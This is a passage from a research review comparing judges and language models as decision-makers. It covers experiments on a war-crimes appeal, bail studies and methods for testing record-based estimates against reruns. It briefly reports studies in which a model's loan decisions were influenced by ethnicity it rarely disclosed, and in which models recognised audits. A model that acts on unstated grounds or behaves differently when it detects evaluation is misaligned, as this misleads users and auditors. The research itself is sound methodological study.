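The method extrapolates the trend to a judge who releases everyone, and there may be no such judge. The trend has to be extended less far in New York, where judges release most defendants, than it would in a stricter court. The method also assumes that the assigned judge affects misconduct only by deciding whether to release the defendant, and that preventing misconduct is the right standard for bail. If judges may lawfully consider something else that differs by race, part of the measured disparity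 could have a lawful explanation.

The two-thirds figure measures something different from a paired rerun that changes only the race in a file. Suppose a judge detains everyone without a job, whatever their race. If unemployment is more common among Black defendants and does not predict misconduct, the method will count the resulting gap as discrimination. Changing only the race in one of that judge's files would not change the decision, so race would fail the influence test. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull count the disparity whatever its source, which makes sense for judging a bail system but does not isolate an unstated ground.

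### What the judges wrote

Even a convincing estimate from court records is little help in measuring how often judges disclose an influence. If a football win produces 14 more asylum grants per 1,000 petitions, no one can tell which petitions the win affected, because each was decided only once. A researcher who wants to know how often judges disclosed the win's influence in their written reasons therefore does not know which decisions to check.

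If judges never cite a factor, we can work out its disclosure rate without knowing which decisions it changed. For example, if no decision in the court gives a football result as a reason, the disclosure rate for football results is zero. This doesn't work for a factor such as a criminal record, which judges routinely cite, including in cases where it made no difference.

Researchers also need the text of the judge's reasons, but court databases often contain only the outcome and a few facts about the case. Spamann notes that in about half of the asylum cases decided on the merits, the judge ruled orally at the end of the hearing. Danziger and colleagues had written verdicts but reported only their length, which averaged 90 words for favorable verdicts and 47 for unfavorable ones. Meier and colleagues worked from case files, without records of what people said at the hearings.

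The closest evidence from the parole study is a survey of 16 board members, including judges, criminologists and social workers. Fifteen thought the order of cases had no relationship to the rulings. One thought prisoners did better later in a session, and nobody chose the pattern the researchers had found. If order did influence the rulings, the members seem to have been unaware of it, so they would probably not have cited it. But they were answering a general question after the fact, and their answers cannot replace a reading of the verdicts.

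In 1988, federal judges across the United States had to decide whether the new federal Sentencing Guidelines were constitutional, and many wrote opinions. These opinions gave Sisk, Heise and Morriss (1998) an unusually good way to compare how judges with different backgrounds reasoned about essentially the same legal problem. The researchers still could not observe how any of those judges would have reasoned with a different background.

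## Experiments that give judges and models the same case file

Studies of court records and paired reruns of language models usually involve different cases, factors and outcomes, any of which could explain why their results differ. A few researchers have avoided this problem by taking an experiment designed for judges and repeating it on a language model. The judges and the model then respond to the same deliberate change in the same material, and both write reasons. These experiments come closest to measuring judges and models in the same way.

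### A war crimes appeal in four versions

The file that researchers have used most comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Momčilo Perišić, the highest-ranking Yugoslav general for much of the Bosnian War, had supplied personnel and arms to the Bosnian Serb army, knowing that it was committing war crimes. In 2011, the tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. The appeal judges had to decide whether the aid must be "specifically directed" at the crimes, or whether any substantial contribution was enough. In 2013, they ruled that specific direction was necessary and acquitted him.

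Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, used this appeal in an experiment, giving 32 US federal judges (31 in later papers) up to 55 minutes each to decide it. The fictitious briefs argued only the point about specific direction, so that every judge faced the same legal question.

*Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) describes the materials in detail. Each judge received one of two earlier rulings by the tribunal. In one, the tribunal said in passing that aid must be specifically directed at a crime, which helped the defendant. In the other, it said the opposite, but that case concerned an officer in the same organization as the people who committed the crimes, so a judge could reasonably treat it as a different situation. Both were therefore weak precedents. Each judge's case also had one of two invented defendants,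 an unsympathetic Serb called Vuković or a sympathetic Croat called Horvat, whose differences had no bearing on the legal question.

Crossing two precedents with two defendants gives four versions of the file, with about eight judges for each. Write A(d, p) for the share of judges who upheld the conviction of defendant d under precedent p. The effect of the defendant is the average of two gaps:

½[A(Vuković, helpful) − A(Horvat, helpful)] + ½[A(Vuković, unhelpful) − A(Horvat, unhelpful)].

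Swapping the roles of defendant and precedent gives the effect of the precedent, so every judge contributes to both estimates.

Judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's, and the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors surveyed by Spamann and Klöhn had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. As a group, the judges were influenced by a ground they left out of their reasons, and they cited one that may have made no difference.

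Both results are less certain than they sound. With about 16 judges per defendant, the margin of error on the 45-point gap is roughly 25 to 30 points, so the real gap might be under 20 points. The margin for the precedent's effect is a little over 30 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an average effect of 20 points. Finding "no detectable effect" is therefore weak evidence that the judges ignored the precedent.

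The two defendants also differed in nationality, biography and attitude, so the experiment can't show which difference the judges responded to. A surname that suggests both race and religion creates the same problem. Judges who disliked Vuković's attitude would have produced the same result as judges who were prejudiced against Serbs.

### GPT-4o and the law students

Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the appeal under conditions they call nearly identical to the judges'. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and the sympathetic portrayal did not, the reverse of the pattern among the judges. Their blog post *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Anthropic's Claude drafted from their paper and they lightly edited, describes their attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. For example, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and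 in another prompt told it to consider sympathy, but it still followed the precedent.

GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the facts that made a defendant sympathetic, but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. It seems to have described its decisions accurately, because changing the defendant made no detectable difference to them. The same dismissal from a judge who had been moved by sympathy would be a false denial of that influence.

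The blog post infers that GPT-4o's legalism is "deeply embedded in its architecture," but the experiment shows only that several prompts failed. GPT-4o's training could explain that failure just as well as its architecture. The experiment also doesn't show whether a different prompt, or further training on judges' actual decisions, would have worked.

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the file to 91 students at elite US law schools. Like GPT-4o's decisions, the students' depended on the law and not on sympathy, while the judges' depended on sympathy and not on the law. The students also divided their time among the documents differently from the judges and wrote different reasons. The contrast between GPT-4o and the judges on this file therefore also exists between people who have only studied law and people who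 have spent years deciding cases, so it is not simply a contrast between machines and people.

In a passage quoted by Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, Posner and Saran call the judges' apparent weakness a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They don't conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge. Even if they are right that judges should sometimes act on sympathy, that doesn't justify leaving it out of the opinion. A prosecutor who lost because the judges liked Horvat would still read an opinion that discussed specific direction and didn't mention sympathy.

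In this case file, the judges had an unstated ground that GPT-4o lacked. This favors the model, but it concerns only one combination of personal traits. It does not show that models are unaffected by who the parties are, since Claude Sonnet 4 based loan decisions partly on ethnicity and rarely mentioned it.

GPT-4o may also have had information that the judges lacked. Only one of the 48 judges in the later Chinese experiment reported any prior knowledge of international criminal law, while GPT-4o may have learned about the Perišić appeal, and perhaps Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, from its training data. Recognizing the appeal alone should have affected all four versions alike, so it does not easily explain why the precedent mattered. But if GPT-4o recognized the experiment, it might have identified the sympathetic portrait as what it was supposed to ignore. Researchers could test this by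 repeating the comparison with a file written after the model's training ended.

### The same appeal in other countries

Liu and colleagues gave a Chinese translation of the appeal to 48 judges attending writing classes at a judicial college in Zhejiang Province. China's Supreme People's Court tells judges not to cite earlier decisions, apart from a small set of officially selected "Guiding Cases", and most Chinese judges say in surveys that precedent has little or no influence on their decisions. The experiment could test that influence without asking the judges about it.

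The researchers kept the two weak precedents and added a strong one, the real ruling that acquitted Perišić, with the names changed and the facts moved to a different army. Because it dealt with exactly the same conduct, a judge who followed it would have had to acquit. The table shows how many judges upheld or reversed the conviction under each combination.

| Precedent | Upheld for Vuković | Upheld for Horvat | Reversed, both defendants |
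|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly unfavorable to the defendant | 9 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Weakly favorable | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 17 (18%) |
| Strongly favorable | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 10 (60%) |

If the precedents had made no difference, results this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Yet only 14 of the 48 judges (29%) mentioned the precedent in their reasons. Eight said they were following it, and six refused to follow it. The computer also recorded that the judges spent an average of 2.9 minutes on the precedent and 0.8 on the statute, and that about two-thirds looked at the precedent first.

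The 14 judges who mentioned the precedent may have accounted for some of its influence, so Liu and colleagues dropped them and found almost the same differences among the other 34. This suggests that the precedent also influenced judges who didn't mention it. But whether a judge mentions a precedent may depend on which one the judge received, so the judges who remain under each precedent may no longer be comparable, even though the original assignment was random.

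American judges generally cited the precedent, often claiming to follow it, but it had no detectable effect on their decisions. Chinese judges seldom cited it but were influenced by it. The experiments don't quite support a contrast between the two countries, because only the Chinese judges received the strong precedent. With the two weak precedents, the Chinese judges' reversal rates were also nearly equal, at 14% and 18%.

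Across all three precedents, Chinese judges upheld Vuković's conviction 23 percentage points more often than Horvat's, a gap that would arise by chance about 10% of the time. Under the two weak precedents alone, 17 of 19 judges upheld Vuković's conviction and 15 of 19 upheld Horvat's, a gap of about ten points, compared with 45 in the American experiment. Most of the overall gap comes from the ten judges who had the strong precedent. That precedent may have given judges who sympathized with Horvat a legal basis for acquitting him, but a split as uneven as the one among those ten would arise by chance about one time in five.

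The Chinese experiment was part of a larger project, reported in *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021), in which 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States decided the appeal and chose a prison sentence. The researchers varied the precedent, the defendant and a sentence anchor, which was a short, medium or long prison term that the judges saw before choosing their own. The effect of precedent was barely detectable. The researchers estimated that it was smaller than the effects of the defendant's traits and the anchor, and they could rule out that it was much larger than either.

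This makes the strong Chinese result harder to generalize. Chinese judges may give more weight to precedent than judges elsewhere, but that would be surprising, since China forbids them to cite it. It is at least as likely that the estimate from ten judges was too high. Liu and colleagues had expected nearly every judge to follow the strong precedent, and they consider an effect of about 45 points entirely plausible.

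*The ICTY Experiment*, an early summary of the project, reported that judges from different countries used the documents in much the same way, and that only their written reasons matched the clichés about their legal systems. That would have suggested that reasons reflect local writing habits more than the process of deciding. The final analysis showed instead that both the reasons and the use of documents differed between countries, but neither differed systematically between common-law countries, which traditionally rely on precedent, and civil-law countries, which traditionally rely on codes.

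### An ordinary car accident

All these results concern one unusual appeal. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) used a case closer to American judges' daily work, giving 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a lawsuit over a car accident. They registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose the analysis with the most interesting result.

The judges had to decide which state's law applied. Klerman and Spamann varied whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, whether the accident happened in Kansas and the parties lived in Nebraska or the reverse, and whether the file made the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic. Under Wyoming's fixed rule, courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use a looser standard, weighing the case's connections to each state. The experiment could therefore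 also test whether a rule constrains judges more than a standard does.

Sympathy had no detectable effect, and there was at best weak evidence that the law did. This seriously complicates the claim that federal judges follow their sympathies instead of the law, but it doesn't directly contradict the first experiment. With about 30 judges in each group, the margin of error could be as much as 25 points, so a moderate effect of sympathy is compatible with both experiments. The sympathetic facts were also different, and an injured motorist may not provoke the same feelings as an accused war criminal.

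Other experiments have found that sympathy affects judges in more familiar areas of law. Researchers writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describe asking judges whether a jail's policy of strip-searching all new inmates was constitutional. Judges were more likely to strike it down when the plaintiff was a female student arrested at a protest rather than a man arrested for a violent crime, even though they knew the ruling would apply to every inmate. Judges were also more willing to admit evidence from a search that turned up several bags of heroin than from one that turned up two marijuana cigarettes. Together, the experiments suggest that sympathy influences judges in some cases and not others, so it is hard to describe the judges' side of the comparison with a single number.

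An earlier draft by Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges unexpectedly awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. They may have thought it unfair to leave an injured person undercompensated, whichever party the file made more likable. A null result can also hide a feeling like this, because an experiment detects only the effects of what its designers varied, and a feeling that all versions of the file provoke equally can influence every decision without producing any difference between them.

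Posner and Saran also repeated this experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), giving the accident case to newer models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Those two reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard. According to University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture by Posner, the judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made factual or legal errors. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they accept that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows.

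The perfect score also limits what the experiment can show about unstated grounds. If a model gives the correct answer in every run of every version, no other factor changed the answer, so sympathy fails the influence test. But the law may have favored one side too clearly for sympathy to change the result. Suppose a model scores a case 10 points in favor of one side on the law and adds two points for a sympathetic opponent. The first side still wins every time. If the law favored it by only one point, the same two points would reverse the result. The war crimes appeal was a better test in this respect because the precedents were weak enough to make either result legally defensible.

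### How judges write the reasons

These experiments compare the reasons with the decision after both are finished. Two sets of experiments on serving Chinese judges examined what happens between the decision and the reasons. The judges Liu and Li tested stretched legal standards, disputed causation, and adjusted their conclusions about whether a law applied at all or what harm a person could have foreseen. Liu and Li conclude that requiring elaborate reasons doesn't guarantee transparency, because judges have so many respectable legal ways to reach the result they prefer.

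That fits the war crimes appeal well. A judge who wanted to acquit Horvat did not need to mention him, because the dispute over specific direction provided an adequate argument for either outcome.

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, gave judges information designed to make them dislike a defendant. Those who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected than those who decided at once. A compulsory period of deliberation had a similar effect, so the benefit may come from slowing down rather than from writing. In a third experiment, judges delegated the writing of their reasons, as many do to law clerks, and this reinforced the bias.

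A fair comparison therefore has to ask judges and models for the decision and the reasons in the same order. In the Chinese version of the war crimes experiment, the judges ticked a box to affirm or reverse and typed brief reasons in a field below it. A model that produces a long chain of thought before answering is closer to the judges who had to write first. If such a model were less affected by sympathy, part of the difference might come from the procedure. Researchers could measure this by testing some judges and some runs of the model in each order.

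The length of the explanation matters for a similar reason. A few bullet points hold less than a full opinion, so a ground may be missing only because the form left little room for it. A model asked for a full opinion would have more opportunities to mention the defendant, if only to say that he is irrelevant.

### Borrowed human benchmarks

Testing only models and taking the human figures from earlier publications is much cheaper. Sierra Liu's *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) did this with five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of ChatGPT 5. One test concerned the "virtuous victim" effect, a tendency to think someone more moral because another person has harmed them. Others concerned halo effects, in which prestige in one respect influences an unrelated judgment. Each model answered each version of a test ten times where possible,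 in a fresh session each time.

In the simplest scenario, a student lends a classmate an iPad, and the classmate either returns it or breaks it. The models rated the lender's character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the iPad was broken, compared with 0.5 points for people in an earlier experiment. The halo effects were mostly smaller in the models than in people. The models rated a death sentence 0.1 to 0.6 points more likely on a ten-point scale when the expert witness was from Ohio State instead of Yale, compared with 1.5 points in the human study.

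None of these benchmarks comes from judges deciding the same file as the models. The figure for expert witnesses comes from jurors, and the one for employers' prestige comes from an analysis of discrimination suits. Sierra Liu also changed names, settings and amounts so that the models would not recognize the original materials. That was a sensible precaution, but it means the scenario differs in each comparison, as well as the decision-maker.

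Some of the apparent differences also come from the limits of the rating scales. In a more serious scenario, a woman meets a man at a party, and in two versions he assaults her. ChatGPT 5 Instant gave her the maximum rating of 9.0 even in the version where nothing happened. Its rating could not rise, so the effect of zero does not show that the model was free of the bias.

Extreme answers can cause the opposite problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded employees an average of $74.5 million when the company was prestigious and $24.3 million when it was ordinary. The ratio of about three matches the human benchmark, but the awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. The largest must have come from the prestigious version, because ten awards averaging $24.3 million add up to only $243 million. If there were ten valid answers for each version, leaving out that run would lower the prestigious average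 to about $47 million and the ratio to 1.9. With so few runs, one unusual answer can determine whether the model looks as biased as people or much less biased.

### One decision per judge, many runs per model

Even when judges and models receive the same file, the comparison measures different things in each. The experiment on judges gives only an average, so it doesn't show how many judges the change affected. In the Chinese experiment, 86% of judges upheld the conviction under the weakly unfavorable precedent and 40% under the strongly favorable one. If those figures are exact, the same arithmetic as in the bail example shows that between 46% and 74% of judges would have decided differently under the other precedent.

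Running a model repeatedly lets researchers compare one decision-maker's decisions on the same case, whereas the experiment on judges compares decisions by different people. Many runs of one model are therefore not equivalent to decisions by many judges.

To see the difference, let pⱼ be the probability that judge j would uphold the conviction, and p̄ the average over all judges. If each judge decides once, the variance of the decisions is

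p̄(1 − p̄) = Var(pⱼ) + E[pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)].

The first term on the right is disagreement between judges, and the second is each judge's own inconsistency. Suppose 60% of the judges uphold the conviction, so the total is 0.24. All of it is disagreement if 60% of the judges would always uphold the conviction and the rest would always reverse it, and all of it is inconsistency if every judge has a 60% chance of upholding it. One decision per judge can't distinguish these possibilities. If a single model upholds the conviction in 60% of its runs, the whole 0.24 is inconsistency, because there is only one decision-maker.

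Studies that find models more consistent than judges can easily confuse disagreement among judges with inconsistency within each judge. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced two fictional offenders, one for rape and one for violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. But the judges' variation included disagreement among 123 people, while the models came from only three families. Any one judge might have been fairly consistent if asked to sentence the same offender several times. A panel of judges should be compared with a large set of independently developed models, though even these might resemble one another more than judges do, since they learn from much of the same text. The judges also received only one version of each case, so their sentences show how much they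 differed but not which facts influenced them.

Even 10,000 runs of the war crimes appeal would not show how GPT-4o would decide a burglary. The same limit applies to judges, as the accident case showed, but models are much more practical when a study needs many files. Giving each of 50 files to 32 different judges would take 1,600 judges, more than five times as many as took part in the seven-country study. Liu and colleagues had trouble finding even 48. In an earlier attempt to recruit Chinese judges by email, only 24 finished and allowed the use of their data.

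Judges and models may also read different amounts of the same file. The file in the Chinese experiment included a trial judgment of about 21,000 characters and a precedent of up to 34,000, far more than anyone could read in the 50 minutes allowed. The judges took about 22 minutes on average and relied heavily on the short briefs. A model that receives the whole file processes all of it. If the model follows the precedent more closely than the judges do, the reason may be that the judges read only a few passages of the precedent.

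Finally, the judges knew they were in an experiment. Liu and colleagues told them it was about legal reasoning and the role of legal materials, and four judges withdrew their data after learning what the researchers had actually been testing. The stated purpose may have encouraged judges to pay more attention to the law than usual. But no one would go to prison because of the decision, so a judge might also have felt freer to follow a hunch. The experiments do not show which effect was stronger.

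A model may also respond to signs that a case is invented, such as an instruction to imagine being a judge on a tribunal that closed years ago. Researchers could vary these signs by presenting the file as a real appeal in some runs and as an exercise in others. Research ethics limit this kind of deception with judges.

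## Testing record-based estimates against experiments

Experiments on judges and studies of court records usually concern different judges and decisions, so it is hard to say why their results disagree. A better check is to apply both methods to the same judges making the same kind of decision. Ebbesen and Konecni (1975), in *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, tried this with judges who set bail in San Diego, and the two methods produced different results.

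### Setting bail on paper and in court

For the experiment, 18 judges each read eight invented robbery files and wrote down the bail they would set. Each file gave the prosecutor's and the defense lawyer's bail recommendations, whether the accused had a felony record, and how strong his ties to the area were. A man with strong ties had lived in San Diego for several years and had a job and family there, while one with weak ties had arrived a month or two earlier, had no job, and had family in northern California. Ebbesen and Konecni varied the four factors independently, so strong ties were as common in files with a high prosecution recommendation as in files with a low one.

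Observers also sat in the felony court while five of the same judges held real bail hearings, and recorded the same four factors, the crime and the bail in 106 cases. For the closest comparison, Ebbesen and Konecni picked out 63 cases in which the four factors matched the levels in the invented files. The table shows roughly how much each factor changed the bail, averaging the amounts the paper reports. The figures for the real hearings are regression estimates.

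| Change | Invented files | Matched real hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ties instead of strong | $1,100 more | $500 more |
| Felony record instead of none | $600 more | No difference |
| Prosecutor recommends about $6,250 instead of $1,600 | $1,000 more | $2,300 more |
| Defense recommends about $1,100 instead of $0 | No difference | $300 more |

Local ties explained more of the variation in bail than any other factor in the written cases, but in court the judges mostly followed the prosecutor. Ebbesen and Konecni concluded that ties and criminal record had virtually no effect on the real decisions. That seems right for criminal record, but the 63 matched cases are too few to rule out a substantial effect of ties, and the result for ties would arise by chance only about 6% of the time if ties made no difference. In the larger set of 102 cases that did not involve murder, however, ties added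 almost nothing to the predictions, so they probably mattered less in court than in the written cases.

### Artificial files or confounded records

The researchers may have been misled by the judges' answers to the invented files. A college student gave the judges the files and told them that the survey was about bail and was for a social psychology class. The judges may have wanted to look fair, and nobody would go to jail because of their answers. Some judges said that certain combinations of facts would never occur in a real hearing. Of the 18 judges, 13 did not preside over any of the hearings, so differences between judges may explain part of the disagreement between the survey and the hearings.

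Engel (2022), in *Judicial Decision-Making*, points out that experiments deliberately remove context to rule out other explanations for the result. The result may therefore not carry over to court. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) argues that only results from fairly realistic experiments, in particular those with real judges, plausibly carry over. The San Diego experiment used real judges, but each file was a one-page list of facts, far shorter than the briefs and judgments in the war crimes appeal.

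Ebbesen and Konecni may also have drawn the wrong conclusion from the court records. A judge may agree with the prosecutor because both are reacting to the same facts, not because the judge is following the prosecutor. The researchers adjusted for the seriousness of the crime, but their scale had only seven levels and put every burglary and theft in the same one. The judges also had a file containing the probation department's bail recommendation. The researchers left this recommendation out of their analysis because lawyers rarely mentioned it in court and, when they did, it matched the prosecutor's. If the judges were following the probation department, the regression would have attributed the department's influence to the prosecutor.

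Ties could also have affected bail through the prosecutor's recommendation. The study's main results don't measure this effect, because both halves compare cases with the same recommendation. In a separate analysis of the recommendations, Ebbesen and Konecni found that prosecutors asked for more bail from defendants with strong ties than from those with weak ties in four of five crime categories. For armed robbery and weapons offenses, the averages were $7,916 for strong ties and $3,750 for weak ties, but these come from only six and two cases, so the pattern may be due to chance. If it is real, strong ties tended to raise bail in court, although they lowered it in the experiment.

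The same researchers later found similar disagreements in sentencing. *Analysis of the Sentencing System* (1982) reports that interviews, a questionnaire, rating scales and simulations each gave a different picture of how San Diego judges chose sentences. It concludes that in real cases the probation officer's recommendation was the only direct cause of the sentence. Their *Criticisms of the Criminal Justice System* (1985) argues that officials often believe they follow policies other than the ones that guide their decisions. If so, unstated grounds would be common in court, but the argument depends on whether the regressions behind it are sound.

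*Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* gives those regressions some support. In two other courts, judges' bail decisions followed earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench. Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. This makes it harder to argue that everyone was reacting to the same facts, though they could all have been reacting to facts the researcher did not record.

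In *Social Psychology and the Law* (1982), Konecni and Ebbesen explain why they came to prefer court files to simulations. A regression on court files may not find what caused the decisions, even though the decisions are real. In San Diego, nobody knew how much the prosecutor's recommendation influenced the judges, so the comparison cannot show which method was wrong.

### LaLonde's test

Labor economists knew the approximate effect of one job training program from an experiment. In the 1970s, the US program National Supported Work gave up to a year of job training to people with very poor employment prospects, such as former offenders and high school dropouts. It chose participants at random from the eligible applicants, so comparing their later earnings with those of the eligible applicants who were not chosen gives an unbiased estimate of the program's effect on earnings.

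LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, asked what an economist would have concluded about a training program without its randomized control group. He replaced that group with people from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS), and applied the standard methods of the time. The table gives some of his estimates of the program's effect on men's annual earnings, in dollars, as reprinted in Imbens and Xu (2024), *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*.

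| Method | Randomized controls | PSID | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 886 | −15,578 | −8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | 798 | −8,067 | −4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth | 847 | 425 | 1,714 |
| Adjusted for everything recorded, including earlier earnings | 662 | −1,228 | −805 |

Every method gave roughly the same answer when it used the randomized controls, but most of the estimates that used the survey groups made a program that probably helped look harmful. Before the program began, the men in the surveys had earned an average of $14,000 or $19,000 a year, depending on the survey, compared with about $3,000 for the participants. Adjusting for a few recorded characteristics did not correct for so large a gap.

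Comparing growth in earnings worked better, and both estimates were within the experiment's margin of error of about $930. But when LaLonde also adjusted for age, the estimates fell to −$749 and $195. An economist without the experiment would have had no good way to choose between these results, because tests of how well each model fitted the data gave little guidance.

Methods have improved since 1986. Imbens and Xu tried ten of them on a subset of the men with longer earnings histories, for whom the experimental estimate is $1,794. With the CPS group, several modern methods came close. With the PSID group, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. Imbens and Xu then used the same methods to estimate the program's effect on earnings in 1975, before the training. That effect must be zero, but every method produced a large negative estimate with the survey data. The methods that came close to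 $1,794 may therefore have done so partly by chance.

Researchers can run this kind of placebo test on court records. If having a public defender appears to affect the number of a defendant's earlier convictions, public defenders' clients must differ from other defendants in some way the regression missed. Passing the test is reassuring but not conclusive. Heyes and Saberian's temperature estimate passed a similar check but did not hold up after Spamann's corrections.

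A method that gets the average right can still be badly wrong about particular people. In the CPS comparison, one modern method gave an average close to the experimental one, but its estimates for men with particular characteristics ran from −$5,667 to $7,102, while the experiment's ran only from −$236 to $3,817. Such a method would be little help in measuring disclosure, which depends on knowing which decisions a ground changed.

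The errors LaLonde found may be larger or smaller than those in estimates from court records. Defendants before the same judge usually have more in common than trainees and a national sample of workers do, although a court database may record less about them.

### The same test on a model's own caseload

LaLonde needed an expensive social program to get his benchmark. With a language model, a researcher can get one for the price of some extra runs:

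1. Give the model a set of real case files and record its decisions.
2. Put the decisions in a table with the few facts that a court database would contain.
3. Estimate the influence of one factor from the table alone, using the methods that researchers apply to judges.
4. Change that factor in each file, rerun the same model several times on both versions, and compare the result with the estimate.

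In an invented example, a model detains 70% of defendants in severe cases and 20% in mild ones, and ignores whether the defendant has a public defender or a private lawyer. Severe cases make up 60% of the public defenders' caseload and 30% of the private lawyers'. The model will then detain 50% of the public defenders' clients (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20) and 35% of the private lawyers' clients (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 20). The detention rates differ by 15 percentage points, even though changing the type of lawyer in the files does not change the model's decisions.

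The gap is the difference in the share of severe cases multiplied by the difference in detention rates, or (0.6 − 0.3) × (70 − 20) = 15 points. Comparing only cases of the same severity would remove the gap if the table records severity correctly. If the table listed a fifth of the severe cases as mild and a fifth of the mild cases as severe, a gap of about 11 points would remain among the cases recorded as severe, and about nine among those recorded as mild.

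The researcher knows everything in the files that the model read, so they can match the table's quality to that of real court data and measure how much less accurate the estimate becomes. They could also check whether the observational designs ranked earlier from weakest to strongest perform in that order.

For the reruns to be a sound benchmark, they must cover the same defendants as the estimate, because changing the lawyer might affect public defenders' clients differently from private lawyers' clients. The model must also treat the reruns like ordinary cases. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and found that the models almost always recognized a transparent audit. The San Diego judges were in a similar position, because they knew that a student was studying them. Submitting one file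 at a time, with the same instructions as in the original caseload, should make the reruns harder to recognize.

### The nearest existing studies

Nobody seems to have published this test on court cases. The closest equivalent is *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which studies reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. A researcher might want to know whether a reward model scores answers higher for being cheerful. Comparing the average scores of cheerful and gloomy answers is like comparing the two groups of defendants. If the gloomy answers also contain more typos, the scores may differ even if mood has no effect on them.

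Reber and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each answer in the opposite mood. The model also tended to correct typos, so they had it rewrite the new version back to the original mood and compared the two rewritten versions, both with the typos corrected. This works if the unintended changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the mood. In their experiments, other differences between the answers strongly affected both the simple comparison of averages and a comparison using a single rewrite.

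Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, used a language model to create the cases as well as the outcomes. They specified which variables could influence which, and the model filled in the values. They could then generate each case's outcome with and without a treatment, hide one of the two, and test how well standard methods recovered the effect. Methods designed for causal questions did better than other methods, but even the best had trouble with effects on individual cases, as in the job-training data.

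A full test would require little more than existing audits. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had language models assess real applications for teaching jobs, and varied the names and other signs of race and gender. Researchers could run the equivalent of LaLonde's test by estimating the same effects from the models' ratings of the unaltered applications and comparing the two sets of results.

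### What the test could teach about judges

A test on real court files would be most informative if a method failed. Suppose a regression finds that the lawyer influenced the model's decisions, but the reruns show no such influence, even though the table contains the charge, the criminal record and everything else in a typical court database. There would then be little reason to trust the same regression on judges, who also react to things that are not in the file. A success would be weaker evidence, because a model reading a file is easier to study than a judge in a courtroom.

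The test could also help interpret the San Diego hearings. A researcher could have a model decide bail from files that contain a prosecutor's recommendation, then fit Ebbesen and Konecni's regression to its decisions. Changing only the recommendation would show whether the regression had exaggerated the recommendation's influence. If it had, the San Diego judges' apparent deference to prosecutors would be more doubtful, though it might still be real.

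Researchers can't use the size of a model's error to correct an estimate for judges. In the invented example, the false gap was 15 points because the model detained 70% of defendants in severe cases and 20% in mild ones. Judges who detained 90% of the same defendants in severe cases and 10% in mild ones would produce a false gap of 24 points. Subtracting the model's 15 would leave 9 points of apparent bias in judges who had ignored the lawyer.

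## Converting effect sizes to one unit

Ebbesen and Konecni measured influence on judges in dollars of bail, and Danziger and colleagues measured it as the share of prisoners whose requests succeeded. Hu and colleagues measured influence on models in the logarithm of a prison sentence. To compare how strongly judges and models respond to a factor, we have to convert these results to a common unit. Statisticians have formulas for most of the conversions, but the converted results can still measure different things.

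### Four units

p₀ is the probability of detention when the bail file shows a local birthplace, and p₁ is the probability when it shows a foreign one. The table gives four common units. The first three examples use a rise in the probability of detention from 70% to 85%, and the last uses a rise in sentence length from 60 to 67 months.

| Unit | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | p₁ − p₀ | 15 points |
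| Odds ratio (OR) | [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)] | 2.43 |
| Standardized difference (d) | ln(OR) × √3/π | 0.49 |
| Change in log months | ln(new months + 1) − ln(old months + 1) | 0.109 |

When the outcome is a quantity, such as the length of a prison sentence, d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual outcomes are spread. A yes-or-no decision has no comparable spread. The conversion therefore assumes that the decision-maker has a hidden leaning toward detention in each case and detains when it passes some threshold. If these leanings follow the bell-shaped logistic distribution, their standard deviation is π/√3, or about 1.81, in units of log odds, so dividing the log odds ratio by 1.81 gives d.

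### Glöckner's d of 1.96

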